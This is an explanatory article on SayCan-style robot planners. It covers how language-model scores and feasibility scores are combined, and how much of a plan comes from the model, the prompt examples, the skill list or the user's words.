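# SayCan-style robot planners: how language scores and feasibility scores are combined, and where the plan comes from

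## What SayCan does and what is being asked about its plans

SayCan is a method for deciding what a robot should do next when a person asks it for something in ordinary language. In its standard example, someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and the sentence goes to a language model, a network trained on text that assigns a probability to any continuation of a given text. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) gives replies from two models. GPT-3, from OpenAI, produced "You could try using a vacuum cleaner." FLAN, a Google model with extra training on answering instructions, apologized for the spill. Xia's lecture slides, *Embodied Reasoning Through Planning with Language and Vision Foundation Models* (2023), add a reply from Google's LaMDA, "Do you want me to find a cleaner?" All three replies would be acceptable in conversation, but a one-armed robot with no vacuum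 cleaner can't act on any of them.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan and describes a robot that responds to the same sort of request by finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it to the person. Everyday Robots, a company that grew out of Alphabet's research division X, built the robot, which has a mobile base and one arm with a two-fingered gripper. It worked in an office kitchen and a replica of that kitchen, with 15 objects and 5 known locations. The language model was PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model that replaced FLAN in August 2022, four months after the first release. The system is old by the field's standards, but *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) still uses it as a leading example of robot planning with language models.

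GPT-3 gave the unusable vacuum cleaner answer, and PaLM helped produce the usable sponge answer. The two cases differ in the model and in nearly everything around it. GPT-3 apparently got only the question. PaLM first got a page of worked examples, could choose only from a fixed list, and had its scores weighed against an estimate of what the robot could do. Any of these differences might explain the sponge. The problem SayCan poses is to work out which of them explains what, in this plan and in others.

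### Skills, policies and affordances

A skill is a short behaviour that the robot can already perform, such as picking up a can or driving to the table. Each skill has a skill description, a short sentence that names it, such as "pick up the apple". The skill list is the fixed set of these descriptions, and every step of a plan has to come from it.

Each skill has a policy, the controller that turns camera images and a skill description into movements of the arm and base. For some skills the designers used conventional motion planning instead of a learned policy, but this doesn't change the outline. The language model helps determine which skill comes next and has no part in the movements.

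The last component is a value function, a learned estimate of the reward a policy will obtain from the present state, which SayCan uses to judge whether a skill would work. Ahn and colleagues set the reward at 1 if the robot completes the skill and 0 if it fails. If a policy succeeds seven times in ten from a certain position, its average reward from there is 0.7, so the value function estimates the chance of success. They relate this to the psychologist J. J. Gibson's term "affordance", which means what a situation allows a particular agent to do. An apple on the counter affords picking up to a robot whose gripper can reach and close around it. In one of the paper's illustrations, the values for picking up a Red Bull can and an apple are high while both are in front of the camera, and all the "pick up" values are low while the robot drives through empty space.

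The resulting number between 0 and 1 is the affordance score, which measures only feasibility. A skill that reliably succeeds at something damaging still gets a high score, so *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* overstates the value function's role when it describes it as a constraint on "impossible or harmful actions". Any protection SayCan offers against harmful steps has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the designers' choice of which skills to list.

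### Bringing an apple

Ahn and colleagues point out that a language model writing freely might respond to "bring me an apple" by saying that the robot could go to a nearby store and buy one. SayCan avoids this by using the model to score sentences rather than write them. The program assembles a text that starts with the prompt examples, which are sample requests and plans written by the designers. It then adds the user's request in the form "How would you bring me an apple?" and the opening of a reply, "I would: 1." The language score for each skill description on the list is the probability the model assigns to that description as the next piece of text.

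The program then multiplies each skill's language score by its affordance score and executes the skill with the highest product. The invented numbers below illustrate how the first step might go, with the apple out of sight.

| Skill description | Language score | Affordance score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the apple | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
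| go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| find a sponge | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |

If the robot used only the language score, it would try to grasp an apple that isn't there, while with only the feasibility score it could just as easily choose to fetch a sponge. "Find an apple" has the highest product of the two scores, so the robot drives to where the apple is. The program adds "find an apple" to the reply, opens a new line, "2.", and scores the options again from the new position. The apple is now in reach, so the feasibility score for picking it up has risen, and "pick up the apple" scores highest. The next steps are "bring it to you", "put down the apple" and finally "done", which is scored like any other entry on the list and ends the loop when it is chosen. If the robot had been holding an apple from the start, the sensible first step would have been to bring it over.

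On the project's website, Ahn and colleagues show a case from the real robot that is similar to the first row of the table. The language model scored picking up the sponge highest, but no sponge was within reach, and the affordance scores changed the choice to "find a sponge".

Written as a formula, the choice at step *n* is

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; p(\ell_\pi \mid i, \ell_{\pi_0}, \ldots, \ell_{\pi_{n-1}}) \; \cdot \; p(c_\pi \mid s_n, \ell_\pi)$$

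where Π is the set of skills, ℓ_π the description of skill π, *i* the instruction, and *s_n* the state of the robot and its surroundings at that moment. The letter *c_π* stands for the event that the skill completes successfully. The left-hand factor is the language score and the right-hand factor the affordance score, "Say" and "Can" respectively. Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication by reading the language score as the chance that a skill is the right one to do next, which is an assumption with consequences of its own.

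The two factors in the formula share few inputs. The instruction *i* appears only in the language score, so the affordance score for "pick up the apple" is the same whether the user asked for an apple or a sponge. The state *s_n* appears only in the affordance score, so the language model's only information about the room comes from the text, which includes the list of steps already chosen. If the robot drops the apple, the text still lists "pick up the apple" as a step taken.

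The program also picks one step at a time. It never holds a complete plan for fetching the apple and compares it with another. The "plan" that Ahn and colleagues later show to human raters is a record of five separate choices. The algorithm itself contains no representation of the whole errand, but something else in the system might, since a language model could in principle score a first step highly because of where it leads.

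### What a plan settles

When people ask where a robot's plan came from, they can mean rather different things, and it helps to take plan content apart.

The aim of a plan is what the robot is meant to bring about. When a user said "I spilled my coke, can you bring me something to clean it up?", SayCan's response was a sponge. When the request was "I spilled my coke, can you bring me a replacement", the response was a can of coke, through a sequence of steps with exactly the same form. Both requests more or less state the aim, but "I spilled my drink, can you help?" doesn't, and a fresh drink would be a defensible response to it.

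A plan also includes steps and their order. A robot has to pick up an apple before it can carry it, but some steps can go in either order. For an instruction to bring a sponge and throw away a soda can, Ahn and colleagues count either errand as a valid start.

Several objects would often satisfy a request, and some part of the system has to select one. Everyday Robots gives the example of "bring me a snack". Finding a banana, a candy bar or a watermelon might each get a high language score as a first step. The watermelon is too large for the robot and the drawer holds no candy bar, so the user gets a banana. In a harder case, from an online demonstration by Google Research, a user who has just exercised asks for "a drink and a snack to recover". The robot brings water and an apple, neither of which the user mentioned. At the first step, the display shows combined scores of 1.00 for "find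 a water", 0.19 for "find an apple" and 0.00 for "find an energy bar". These scores must be rescaled, because the winning step always shows 1.00. The demonstration runs a variant of SayCan in which the language model first writes a sentence interpreting the request. Here that sentence is "I will bring a water bottle and an apple", so in this variant the objects are largely chosen before the skills are scored.

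Finally, the planner must decide when to stop. In the demonstration, the robot delivers the water, then goes back for the apple, and "done" gets the highest score only after it puts the apple down, at the ninth step. If the robot had stopped after the fourth step, it would have failed the request even though all four steps were good. A request for one soda and a request for two differ mainly in when the robot should stop.

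### Where the content could come from

The language model is the obvious candidate for the source of the plans, because PaLM's training text contains a great deal about spills, snacks and exercise, and no other component has anything comparable. If the plan for the tired athlete reflects an association between recovery and water, that association is most likely in PaLM.

The skill list and its value functions are another possible source of the plan. According to an account published by Brown University (2022), the robot learned its library of physical actions through its own training, separately from PaLM. The list excludes the vacuum cleaner before any scoring, and the value functions then distinguish among the listed skills by what is within reach.

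Besides supplying the parts, the designers chose to multiply the scores, wrote the prompt examples, and set some of the numbers by hand. The affordance score is always 1.0 for putting an object down and 0.1 for "done". One of the prompt's 17 examples is a request to bring an orange, followed by the plan "find an orange", "pick up the orange", "bring it to you", "put down the orange", "done". Replacing the orange with an apple gives the complete apple plan, in order. Another example answers a request for snacks with a Twix and some dried fruit, which shows the model how to choose when the user leaves the choice open.

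The user's words also contribute to the plan. The test instructions in the paper range from "pick up the apple and bring it to me", which already contains most of the plan, to "bring me something to eat", which contains little more than an aim. When a person asks for an apple, it would be strange to credit the language model with the aim of fetching one.

These possible sources of the plan overlap somewhat. For instance, the designers also chose the skills on the list, and people wrote PaLM's training text. A workable test is to change one source, hold the others fixed, and see which part of the plan changes. Experiments that remove or replace a component, called ablations, do this directly, but only for the components somebody thought to vary. The test can also show that two sources jointly determine part of the plan. In the snack example, the language scores put the banana among three contenders,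 and the affordance scores removed the other two. If either set of scores changed, the robot may bring back something else or nothing.

### Why the source of a plan matters

A robot that carries out a long errand looks as if something in it wants the result. Popular Science's *Google's new robot butler was trained on social media and Wikipedia articles* reports a demonstration in which a researcher typed "I'm hungry" and the robot "considered the statement", rolled to a counter and returned with a bag of chips. That description is natural because nobody had asked the robot for chips or anything else.

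*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), an essay on when words like "knows" and "believes" fit systems of this kind, uses SayCan as its example of a language model with a body. Shanahan allows that a user might say the robot knew a cup was nearby if it offered one and then fetched it. Here he follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. But he thinks a careful engineer would hesitate to say that the robot really understood the situation, especially if it can perform only a handful of actions in a controlled setting, and he holds that the answer for any such system "depends on exactly how the LLM is embodied". In a later clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he again defends loose talk of beliefs as natural but urges caution about taking it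 literally. Shanahan writes about knowledge and belief, but wanting raises a similar and arguably sharper difficulty, because a desire is supposed to belong to somebody.

The possible answers also lead to different predictions. If the choice of chips came from an association in PaLM between hunger and snacks, a different language model might send the robot for an apple. If it came from the prompt, editing one line of the prompt would do the same. If chips were the only food the robot could reliably pick up, neither change would matter until someone trained the robot to grasp something else.

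## How the language model scores the next step

Whether a choice like the bag of chips came from PaLM or from the prompt depends partly on what PaLM computes. A chatbot program uses a language model to write a reply by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. SayCan's program uses the model only to score sentences already on the skill list. Ahn and colleagues released a notebook with a simplified version of SayCan, in which GPT-3 is the language model and a simulated arm moves coloured blocks around a tabletop. In a reposted copy of that notebook, titled *use knowledge and ground truth to improve reliability of LMM generated contents*, the program requests no new words from GPT-3, only the probabilities of the text it has just sent.

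Ahn and colleagues report that even with worked examples in the prompt, a language model sometimes writes steps the robot can't perform, or writes them in a form that a program can't easily split up. Scoring a list of skills rules out both problems, though letting the model write would be simpler. Scoring also gives every skill on the list a number, so the affordance scores can promote another skill when the model's first choice isn't feasible. If the model wrote only "pick up the sponge" and no sponge was in reach, there would be no second choice to promote. The drawback of scoring is that PaLM can contribute only through the exact wording of the list.

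### Token by token

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for one token at a time. The probability of a whole skill description follows from the chain rule of probability. The program takes the probability of the first token given the text so far, multiplies it by the probability of the second token given the text so far and the first token, and continues to the end:

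$$p(\ell \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(w_j \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1})$$

Here *x* is everything already in the text (the prompt examples, the instruction and the steps chosen so far), and *w*₁ to *w*ₘ are the tokens of the description ℓ. The probabilities in the next table are invented, and each word counts as one token. In this example, the user has spilled a drink. The first three rows are different names the designers might have given the same skill.

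| Skill description | Token probabilities | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| find a sponge | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.360 |
| find a cleaning sponge | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.029 |
| find an sponge | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| find a coke can | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.06 × 0.9 | 0.039 |

With "find a sponge" on the list, the sponge scores about nine times higher than the coke can. If the designers had written "find a cleaning sponge" instead, the coke can would score higher, even though the longer name describes the job better and the robot would move in the same way.

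No factor in the product is larger than 1, so an extra token can lower a score but never raise it. The less predictable the token, the more it lowers the score. Adding "can" after "coke" lowers the probability by only a tenth. Adding "cleaning" before "sponge" removes nearly all of it, because most people would just write "sponge".

Google's notebook does the same calculation by adding the logarithms of the token probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. It doesn't correct for the number of tokens, and Ahn and colleagues don't describe any such correction for the kitchen robot. In the notebook, the model scores 53 options, of which 52 look like "robot.pick_and_place(blue block, top left corner)" and the other is "done()". The length penalty on the long options is probably smaller than their token counts suggest. The prompt contains six examples in the same code-like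 format, so once an option has begun with "robot", the tokens up to the bracket should be close to certain, and most of the difference between options comes from the colour and the destination.

Ahn and colleagues list the kind of error in the "find an sponge" row among their practical lessons on writing the prompt. They found that misspelled skill names, or "a" where "an" is correct, can distort the scores. The user's spelling matters much less because the same instruction comes before every option and the program never scores it. The paper's test instructions include deliberate errors, such as a request to move the "ppsi" to the close "cuonter".

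### Several ways to say the same thing

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied this weakness in multiple-choice tests in *Surface Form Competition*. A surface form is a particular string of words, and strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model assigns much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't among the options, so "whirlpool bath" gets a low score and a silly option can score higher. In another example, GPT-3 assigned a log probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" as the reason a bar closed, and about −20 to "it was 3:30 AM". It rated the first answer roughly 55 times as probable as the second, though they mean almost the same thing.

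There are two common repairs. One is to divide the summed logarithms by the number of tokens, which gives an average per token. Holtzman and colleagues propose the other, which compares the option's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral piece of text:

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{question})}{p(\ell \mid \text{neutral text})}$$

This corrects for phrases that are rare in any context. In the invented example, suppose that after a neutral request "find a cleaning sponge" has probability 0.0006 and "find a coke can" has 0.02. The sponge's ratio is then 48 and the coke can's is about 2, so the sponge scores higher even though its description is a less common phrase. Averaging over tokens wouldn't have helped, since both descriptions have four.

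Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on 16 sets of questions. The results below are for the largest GPT-3 model, in percent correct.

| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | Ratio to neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

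The ratio was best or tied for best on ten of the 16 sets, but each of the three rules did best on at least one, and the margins are large. All three were applied to the same model, so SayCan's choice of raw probability could by itself change which skill ranks first. These results don't show that another rule would have worked better for SayCan.

The ratio would cause its own problems in a robot planner. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) points out that the ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. SayCan's multiplication relies on the language score being one. The paper also notes that the ratio lowers the scores of answers that suit many questions. A household robot has many steps like that, such as "bring it to you", which is the right step after picking up almost anything.

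Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out how much harm the competition can do. They add up the model's probabilities for all the listed options, and the remainder is the most that unlisted synonyms could have taken. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still score higher. In tests with six models and three sets of questions, putting the options in the prompt, together with as little as one worked example, removed the effect in most cases. But for two of the models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, accuracy dropped substantially when the prompt showed the options.

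SayCan's standard prompt shows the model how the skill list is phrased, but not which objects the robot can handle. Because its examples use the list's phrasing, "grab the apple" and "locate an apple" should lose most of their probability to "pick up the apple" and "find an apple". But when a user wants something crunchy, PaLM may spread its probability over crackers, pretzels and nuts, none of which the kitchen has, leaving less for "multigrain chips". Ahn and colleagues don't report how much probability fell outside the list, so it's hard to say how often this changed a step.

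Even if every object had exactly one name, the model would still split its probability among equally good actions. One request in the notebook is "put all the blocks in different corners". With four blocks and four corners, there are 16 equally good first moves. Suppose the model puts 0.9 of its probability on moving some block to some corner and 0.1 on "done()". If the 0.9 is split evenly, each move gets 0.9 ÷ 16, or about 0.056, so "done()" has the highest language score even though continuing is nine times as probable as stopping. The designers' hand-set discount on "done" partly offsets this. The same problem affects "bring me a snack" in the kitchen, where the probability of fetching food is split among the chips, the apple and the energy bar.

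### What the prompt examples contribute

PaLM's prompt begins with a greeting from a robot that says it works in an office kitchen and offers to explain how it would carry out tasks. The 17 examples follow. Ahn and colleagues found that numbering the steps worked better than joining them with phrases like "and then", and that putting each step on its own line also helped. They wrote the requests as questions ("How would you...") because PaLM did better with a dialogue. Users could still give plain orders when the robot was running.

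Some of the examples supply much of a plan's content. In one, the robot is asked to throw away a coffee cup, and the plan is to find the cup, pick it up, go to the trash can and put it down. The robot has no throwing skill, so this example shows PaLM which skills to use when a test instruction asks the robot to throw away an apple. In another example, the user has finished a drink and wants it thrown away but doesn't name it, and the plan begins with "find a sprite can". This shows PaLM that a plan should name a specific object even when the request doesn't.

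Some of the examples are also inconsistent. The plan for bringing an orange starts with finding it, but the plan for bringing the peanuts starts with picking them up. A model prompted with both would plausibly give some probability to either opening, and the affordance scores can then determine which one is chosen. This inconsistency may partly explain why PaLM once ranked picking up the sponge highest when no sponge was within reach.

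None of the 17 examples mentions a spill, and in the only one with a sponge, the robot takes it from the counter to the sink. The link between a spilled drink and a sponge therefore has to come from PaLM, while the pattern of finding, picking up and bringing could come directly from the examples. Making that link is perhaps easier than it sounds, since the sponge was the only cleaning tool among the kitchen's 15 objects.

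Ahn and colleagues built a text-only simulator to try out prompts without running the robot. Given an instruction and its correct sequence of skills, the simulator produces affordance scores that agree with that sequence, along with some distracting ones. They checked whether SayCan recovered the correct sequence for 50 instructions, and counted successes both with and without requiring the plan to end with "done".

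| Examples in the prompt | Correct, ending not required | Correct, and ends itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 64% |
| 2 | 76% | 68% |
| 4 | 84% | 82% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% |
| All 17 | 88% | 88% |

(The paper's text gives 54% where its table has 52%, a difference of one instruction.)

With no examples, the model could already handle "Can I have a redbull please?" and a request to move a bag of chips from the table to the counter, but it almost never ended its plans. The first example raised the number of instructions handled correctly by 27 when the model had to end the plan itself and by only 11 when it didn't, so much of the improvement came from finishing with "done". Later examples brought smaller gains. With four examples, most of the remaining errors were in requests that needed many steps. The drop at eight examples is one or two instructions and probably isn't meaningful.

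The 52% figure reflects help from the simulator's affordance scores as well as what PaLM knows. Those scores agreed with the correct answer, so they presumably ruled out many wrong steps that the planner would otherwise have chosen for their higher language scores. The test also varied the number of examples in the prompt, but the published results don't show what happens when the same number of examples covers different tasks.

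The examples in the prompt can push the plan towards their own content. Ahn and colleagues warn that examples which dwell on one object bias the choice towards it, so a prompt full of apples makes the apple's score unreliable. They seem to have acted on this, since most of the things in their prompt, such as the Twix, the cheese and the oatmeal, weren't among the robot's 15 objects. Only the water bottle, the sponge and the coke can appear in both. The examples never mention apples, so the apple that the robot brings to the user after a workout can't have been copied from them.

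The same paper gives some evidence that an instruction's wording needn't resemble the examples. Ahn and colleagues translated three requests into Chinese, French and Spanish without changing the planner. The requests were to bring a coke, throw away a coke can and fetch something to clean up a spilled coke. The planner produced correct plans for eight of the nine translations and failed on the French request about the spill. Simple word matching can't explain the Chinese successes, because those requests share no words with an English prompt. PaLM had learned from text in many languages and could connect a Chinese request with an English skill description. The test shows that the model can handle requests in other languages, but it gives much less evidence about unfamiliar kinds of tasks, because the first two requests closely match examples in the prompt apart from their language.

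### Larger and smaller models

If PaLM supplies the link between spills and sponges, a weaker model should supply fewer such links. Ahn and colleagues compared four models on the same 101 instructions. Three were versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the fourth was the older FLAN model with 137 billion.

In this comparison, each model wrote its plan freely instead of scoring skills, and the program replaced each written step with the skill description closest to it in meaning. It measured closeness with a sentence encoder, a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. The value functions weren't used. The planning success rates therefore measure the plans the models write, but it's fairly safe to assume they also apply to scoring, because writing and scoring depend on the same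 token probabilities.

| Kind of instruction | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | FLAN 137B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill is enough | 20% | 73% | 87% | 40% |
| Objects or places described indirectly | 20% | 47% | 53% | 40% |
| Actions described indirectly | 60% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out by the user | 67% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Answer depends on the robot's situation | 27% | 27% | 36% | 0% |
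| Requests from members of the public | 47% | 73% | 80% | 47% |
| Many steps | 20% | 73% | 60% | 0% |
| All 101 | 38% | 72% | 74% | 43% |

Increasing PaLM from 8 to 62 billion parameters nearly doubled its success rate. Increasing it to 540 billion added two successes out of 101 instructions, and the 62-billion model did better on requests with many steps. Size alone can't explain the results, since FLAN has more than twice as many parameters as the 62-billion PaLM model and did far worse. Ahn and colleagues suggest that PaLM did better because its training data was broader and of higher quality. The gap was smaller on the full robot, where FLAN planned 70% of instructions correctly and PaLM planned 84%.

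The models' success depended on how the user phrased the request. When the user spelled out the steps ("pick up the apple and bring it to me"), even the smallest model got two thirds of the plans right, because the instruction and the prompt examples together contain almost everything the plan needs. When the user described the object indirectly ("something to quench my thirst"), the model had to choose the object itself. The smallest model's success rate fell to 20%, and the largest model reached only 53%.

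All the models did badly when the right plan depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it was already holding the can. This is expected, because the value functions had been removed and the models had no other information about the room. The low pass rates for single-skill requests are harder to explain. To pass, a plan had to contain the right skill and then stop. Most of the examples in the prompt have several steps, so the small model may have continued when it should have stopped. Ahn and colleagues don't break these errors down.

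### Negation and the written explanation

SayCan has trouble with requests that rule something out, such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Ahn and colleagues think the planner inherits this weakness from language models in general. It could arise during scoring because mentioning an apple makes "find an apple" a more probable continuation, and the word "isn't" has to outweigh that effect. The planner also struggled with requests that identify an object by a property, such as drinks with caffeine.

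In a variant that Google Research demonstrated online, PaLM writes a one-sentence explanation of the request before the scoring starts. Asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, PaLM named the lime soda in its explanation, and the robot's plan followed from that. When a user complained that a snack was too small and asked for something more filling, the explanation named the multigrain chips. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer.

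These are selected successes, and Ahn and colleagues don't report success rates with and without the explanation. They also changed the prompt in other ways. The new version names all 15 objects in the scene, which the standard prompt never does. One of its seven examples is a request for "something that isn't a fruit", followed by a plan to bring an energy bar. So the improvement might come from the written reasoning, the list of objects, or a worked example of negation to copy. The list alone could plausibly help, given what Wiegreffe and colleagues found about showing a model its options. Separating these causes would require adding the three changes one at a time.

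The wording of the explanation affects the language scores. Once the text contains a promise to bring the lime soda, "find a lime soda" mostly repeats words already there, so its score rises. PaLM writes the explanation before the program multiplies in any affordance scores, so it can commit the plan to a drink that the robot can't pick up.

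## The skill list as the limit on what can be planned

The robot acts only on entries from the skill list, though PaLM's written explanation can mention any drink. The designers wrote that list before any user made a request, and it determines much of every plan before the program computes a score.

### Which skills reached the planner

Ahn and colleagues describe 551 skills in seven families, covering 17 objects. They based the skills on what people might commonly ask of a kitchen robot, but gave the planner only some of them.

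| Skill | Available to the planner? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Yes | The learned policy worked well enough |
| Go to a place or find an object | Yes | Ordinary navigation software handles it, with object locations known in advance |
| Put down an object | Yes | A scripted movement replaced a learned skill that suited only objects with a right way up |
| Knock an object over | No | Not naturally part of a long task |
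| Move one object near another | No | Not naturally part of a long task |
| Open a drawer | Not at first | Too unreliable for long plans |

The research team chose the skill list without any input from PaLM. The paper credits five people with designing or implementing SayCan and twelve with the manipulation policies, but it doesn't specify who decided on the list.

The reasons for leaving skills out aren't equally well supported. The team could measure how often drawer opening failed, because a person watched the robots attempt each skill and recorded the successes. The claim that moving one object near another doesn't belong in long tasks is a judgement about what people want from a robot, and someone laying a table might well want the cup next to the plate.

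The remaining skills use about six sentence forms: "find", "pick up", "go to", "put down", "bring it to you" and "done". With 15 objects and five locations, that makes roughly 50 entries. These allow more than six million four-step sequences, but any plan can change only where the robot and the objects are.

Some of the test instructions require more than that, such as recycling a coke can, composting an apple, and throwing away a bag of chips. The only bin among the five locations was a trash can, so all three plans presumably ended there. In the replica kitchen, human raters accepted all 15 plans for this group of instructions, even though the robot had no way to treat recycling, compost and rubbish differently.

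The skill list also influenced which requests SayCan was tested on. Ahn and colleagues collected some of them by telling people in the office kitchen what the robot could do, then asking them to give it commands. SayCan's 84% planning success rate therefore applies mostly to requests that its skills could satisfy, and it gives little idea of how the planner would handle unrestricted requests.

### Help with a spill

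When a user says "I spilled something, can you help?", SayCan's plan is "find a sponge", "pick up the sponge", "bring it to you", "done". The robot hands over the sponge but doesn't wipe up the spill. It has no wiping skill, so no combination of scores could have put wiping into the plan.

The idea that a sponge is relevant came from PaLM, but the idea that helping means carrying something somewhere came from the skill list. The same list would also have allowed the robot to fetch a fresh drink, take the empty can to the trash, or leave a sponge on the table. The choice of what to carry and where depended on PaLM's scores, probably with some help from the prompt examples.

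If the skill list had included "wipe the table", PaLM would probably have scored it highly once the robot was holding the sponge, because wiping usually comes next in ordinary writing about spills. Ahn and colleagues didn't test this. None of their 101 test instructions is a request to wipe anything, and the three that mention a spill are all requests to bring something.

The robot's plan stops after fetching the sponge because nobody gave the robot a skill for wiping, so the missing step is not evidence about what PaLM scores as helpful. A person who stopped at the same point would show something about their attitude to the mess, since they might be leaving the work to whoever spilled the drink.

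Ichter and Hausman present the closed list as a safety benefit, because it restricts the language model to "pre-selected responses". But the list has no skill for telling the user that the robot can't do what they asked. If someone asks it to mop the floor, the robot either performs whichever listed skill scores highest or stops without explanation.

### Writing freely and matching each step to the list

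The alternative to scoring is to let the model write freely and have a program match each step to the list, as Ahn and colleagues did to compare language models. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) developed this method in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, using a simulated household called VirtualHome. Its 42 basic actions, such as "walk" and "open", combine with its objects to give 47,522 allowed steps.

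For a task such as "get glass of milk", the program starts the prompt with a similar task and its plan. The language model then writes several candidate phrases for the next step. A separate sentence encoder compares these phrases with all the allowed steps, and the program chooses the allowed step *a* with the highest score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \left[ \max_{\hat{a}} \; \cos\big(f(\hat{a}), f(a)\big) + \beta \, P(\hat{a}) \right]$$

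Here *â* is a phrase the model wrote, *f* is the encoder, and the cosine measures how close two sentences are in meaning. *P(â)* is the average log probability of the phrase's tokens, and β sets its weight. The program adds the allowed step to the text in place of the model's own words, so the next phrase continues from something the simulated agent can do. It ends the plan if no allowed step scores above a threshold, or if most of the model's candidates are blank.

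The exact wording of the list matters less here than in SayCan. If the model writes "open TV", the planner can still choose the allowed step "switch on TV", and "find a cleaning sponge" would work as well as "find a sponge".

Huang and colleagues measured how often the simulator could run the plans and asked ten people to judge whether each plan would complete its task. Codex, in the table below, is an OpenAI model trained on program code.

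| Source of the plan | Simulator could run it | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, writing freely | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, matched to allowed steps | 73% | 66% |
| Codex, writing freely | 18% | 65% |
| Codex, matched to allowed steps | 79% | 55% |
| People, using only allowed steps | 100% | 70% |

Matching made most of the plans runnable, but correctness fell by 10 to 12 points. The standard errors are between 5 and 8 points, so neither drop is conclusive alone, though correctness fell for both models. Huang and colleagues found that the encoder handled compound phrases such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly. Other plans ended too early because VirtualHome had no action close enough to what the model wrote.

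The last row of the table suggests that a closed list makes plans worse whether a person or a model does the planning. Raters accepted 70% of the plans written by people restricted to the allowed steps, somewhat below the rate for GPT-3's unrestricted plans. Even a list of 47,522 steps wasn't enough for some ordinary household tasks, and SayCan's kitchen robot had a list of about 50.

Matching each step PaLM writes to the nearest skill on the list wouldn't get the spill wiped either. PaLM might write "wipe up the spill", and the nearest entry might be "pick up the sponge", so the robot would do that instead. But the written plan would leave a record, which could be compared with the matched plan to see what the list had removed. SayCan leaves no such record because it only scores sentences on the list.

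Matching also loses the skill probabilities that SayCan combines with the affordance scores. The encoder's score for each allowed step measures only how similar two sentences are, and "pick up the coke" can closely resemble "pick up the sponge" even when only one of them would be useful. On the kitchen instructions, PaLM's planning success rate was ten percentage points lower with this method than with SayCan.

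### Putting the drawers back

When Ahn and colleagues revised their paper to include PaLM, they also added the drawer skills they had left out. The robot already had learned policies for drawers, and PaLM needed no retraining. The team added entries such as "open the drawer" and "put the coke in the drawer" to the skill list, wrote a rule for the new skills' affordance scores, and added three examples to the prompt.

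The rule treats every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot is next to the drawer. It rates opening a drawer and putting a can into a closed one as equally possible, so it can't make the planner open the drawer first. That order has to come from PaLM or the prompt examples.

The examples contain most of it. In one, a request to restock orange juice leads to a plan to go to the drawers, open the drawer, put the orange juice in, close the drawer and stop. The team then tested these instructions:

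| Instruction | Planned correctly | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Restock the coke into the drawer | 100% | 17% |
| Hide the 7up in the drawer | 100% | 83% |
| Restock the coke and pepsi into the drawer | 100% | 0% |
| All 21 queries | 100% | 33% |

The published breakdown lists only these three instructions, so the 21 queries apparently repeated them. The first instruction differs from the prompt's orange juice example only in the drink, and another prompt example restocks two bottles, much like the request for coke and pepsi. The perfect planning score is therefore weak evidence that PaLM could plan with drawer skills it had only seen named on the list.

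In one illustrated run, the one-armed robot is asked for rice chips from a drawer and has to take them out, set them on the counter, close the drawer and pick them up again. None of the three new examples includes taking anything out of a drawer, so PaLM must have contributed more here, though this is a single case that the team chose to show.

In most of the execution failures, the robot didn't open the drawer far enough to put anything in or didn't close it completely. The team had originally left the drawer skills out because they were unreliable, and these results support that decision.

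In their conclusion, Ahn and colleagues say the main bottleneck is "the range and capabilities of the underlying skills". No entry describes wiping, so the spill is a problem of range. With the drawers, the problem is capability, because the plan was right but the robot usually couldn't carry it out. Adding entries and examples takes much less work than training a reliable policy for them.

### Programs in place of a list

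*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of robot programs written by AI models, describes a spectrum of ways for a language model to direct a robot. SayCan, at one end, chooses from "a fixed menu". At the other end, the model writes a program, an approach that *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced.

Code as Policies gives the example of a request to move a coke can "a bit to the right". SayCan could do this only if someone had listed a skill for it. In Code as Policies, the language model writes a few lines of Python that grip the can, read the gripper's position, add 0.1 to one coordinate, move there and let go. Programs can also contain loops and conditions, so a robot can keep driving around a barstool until its camera detects a banana.

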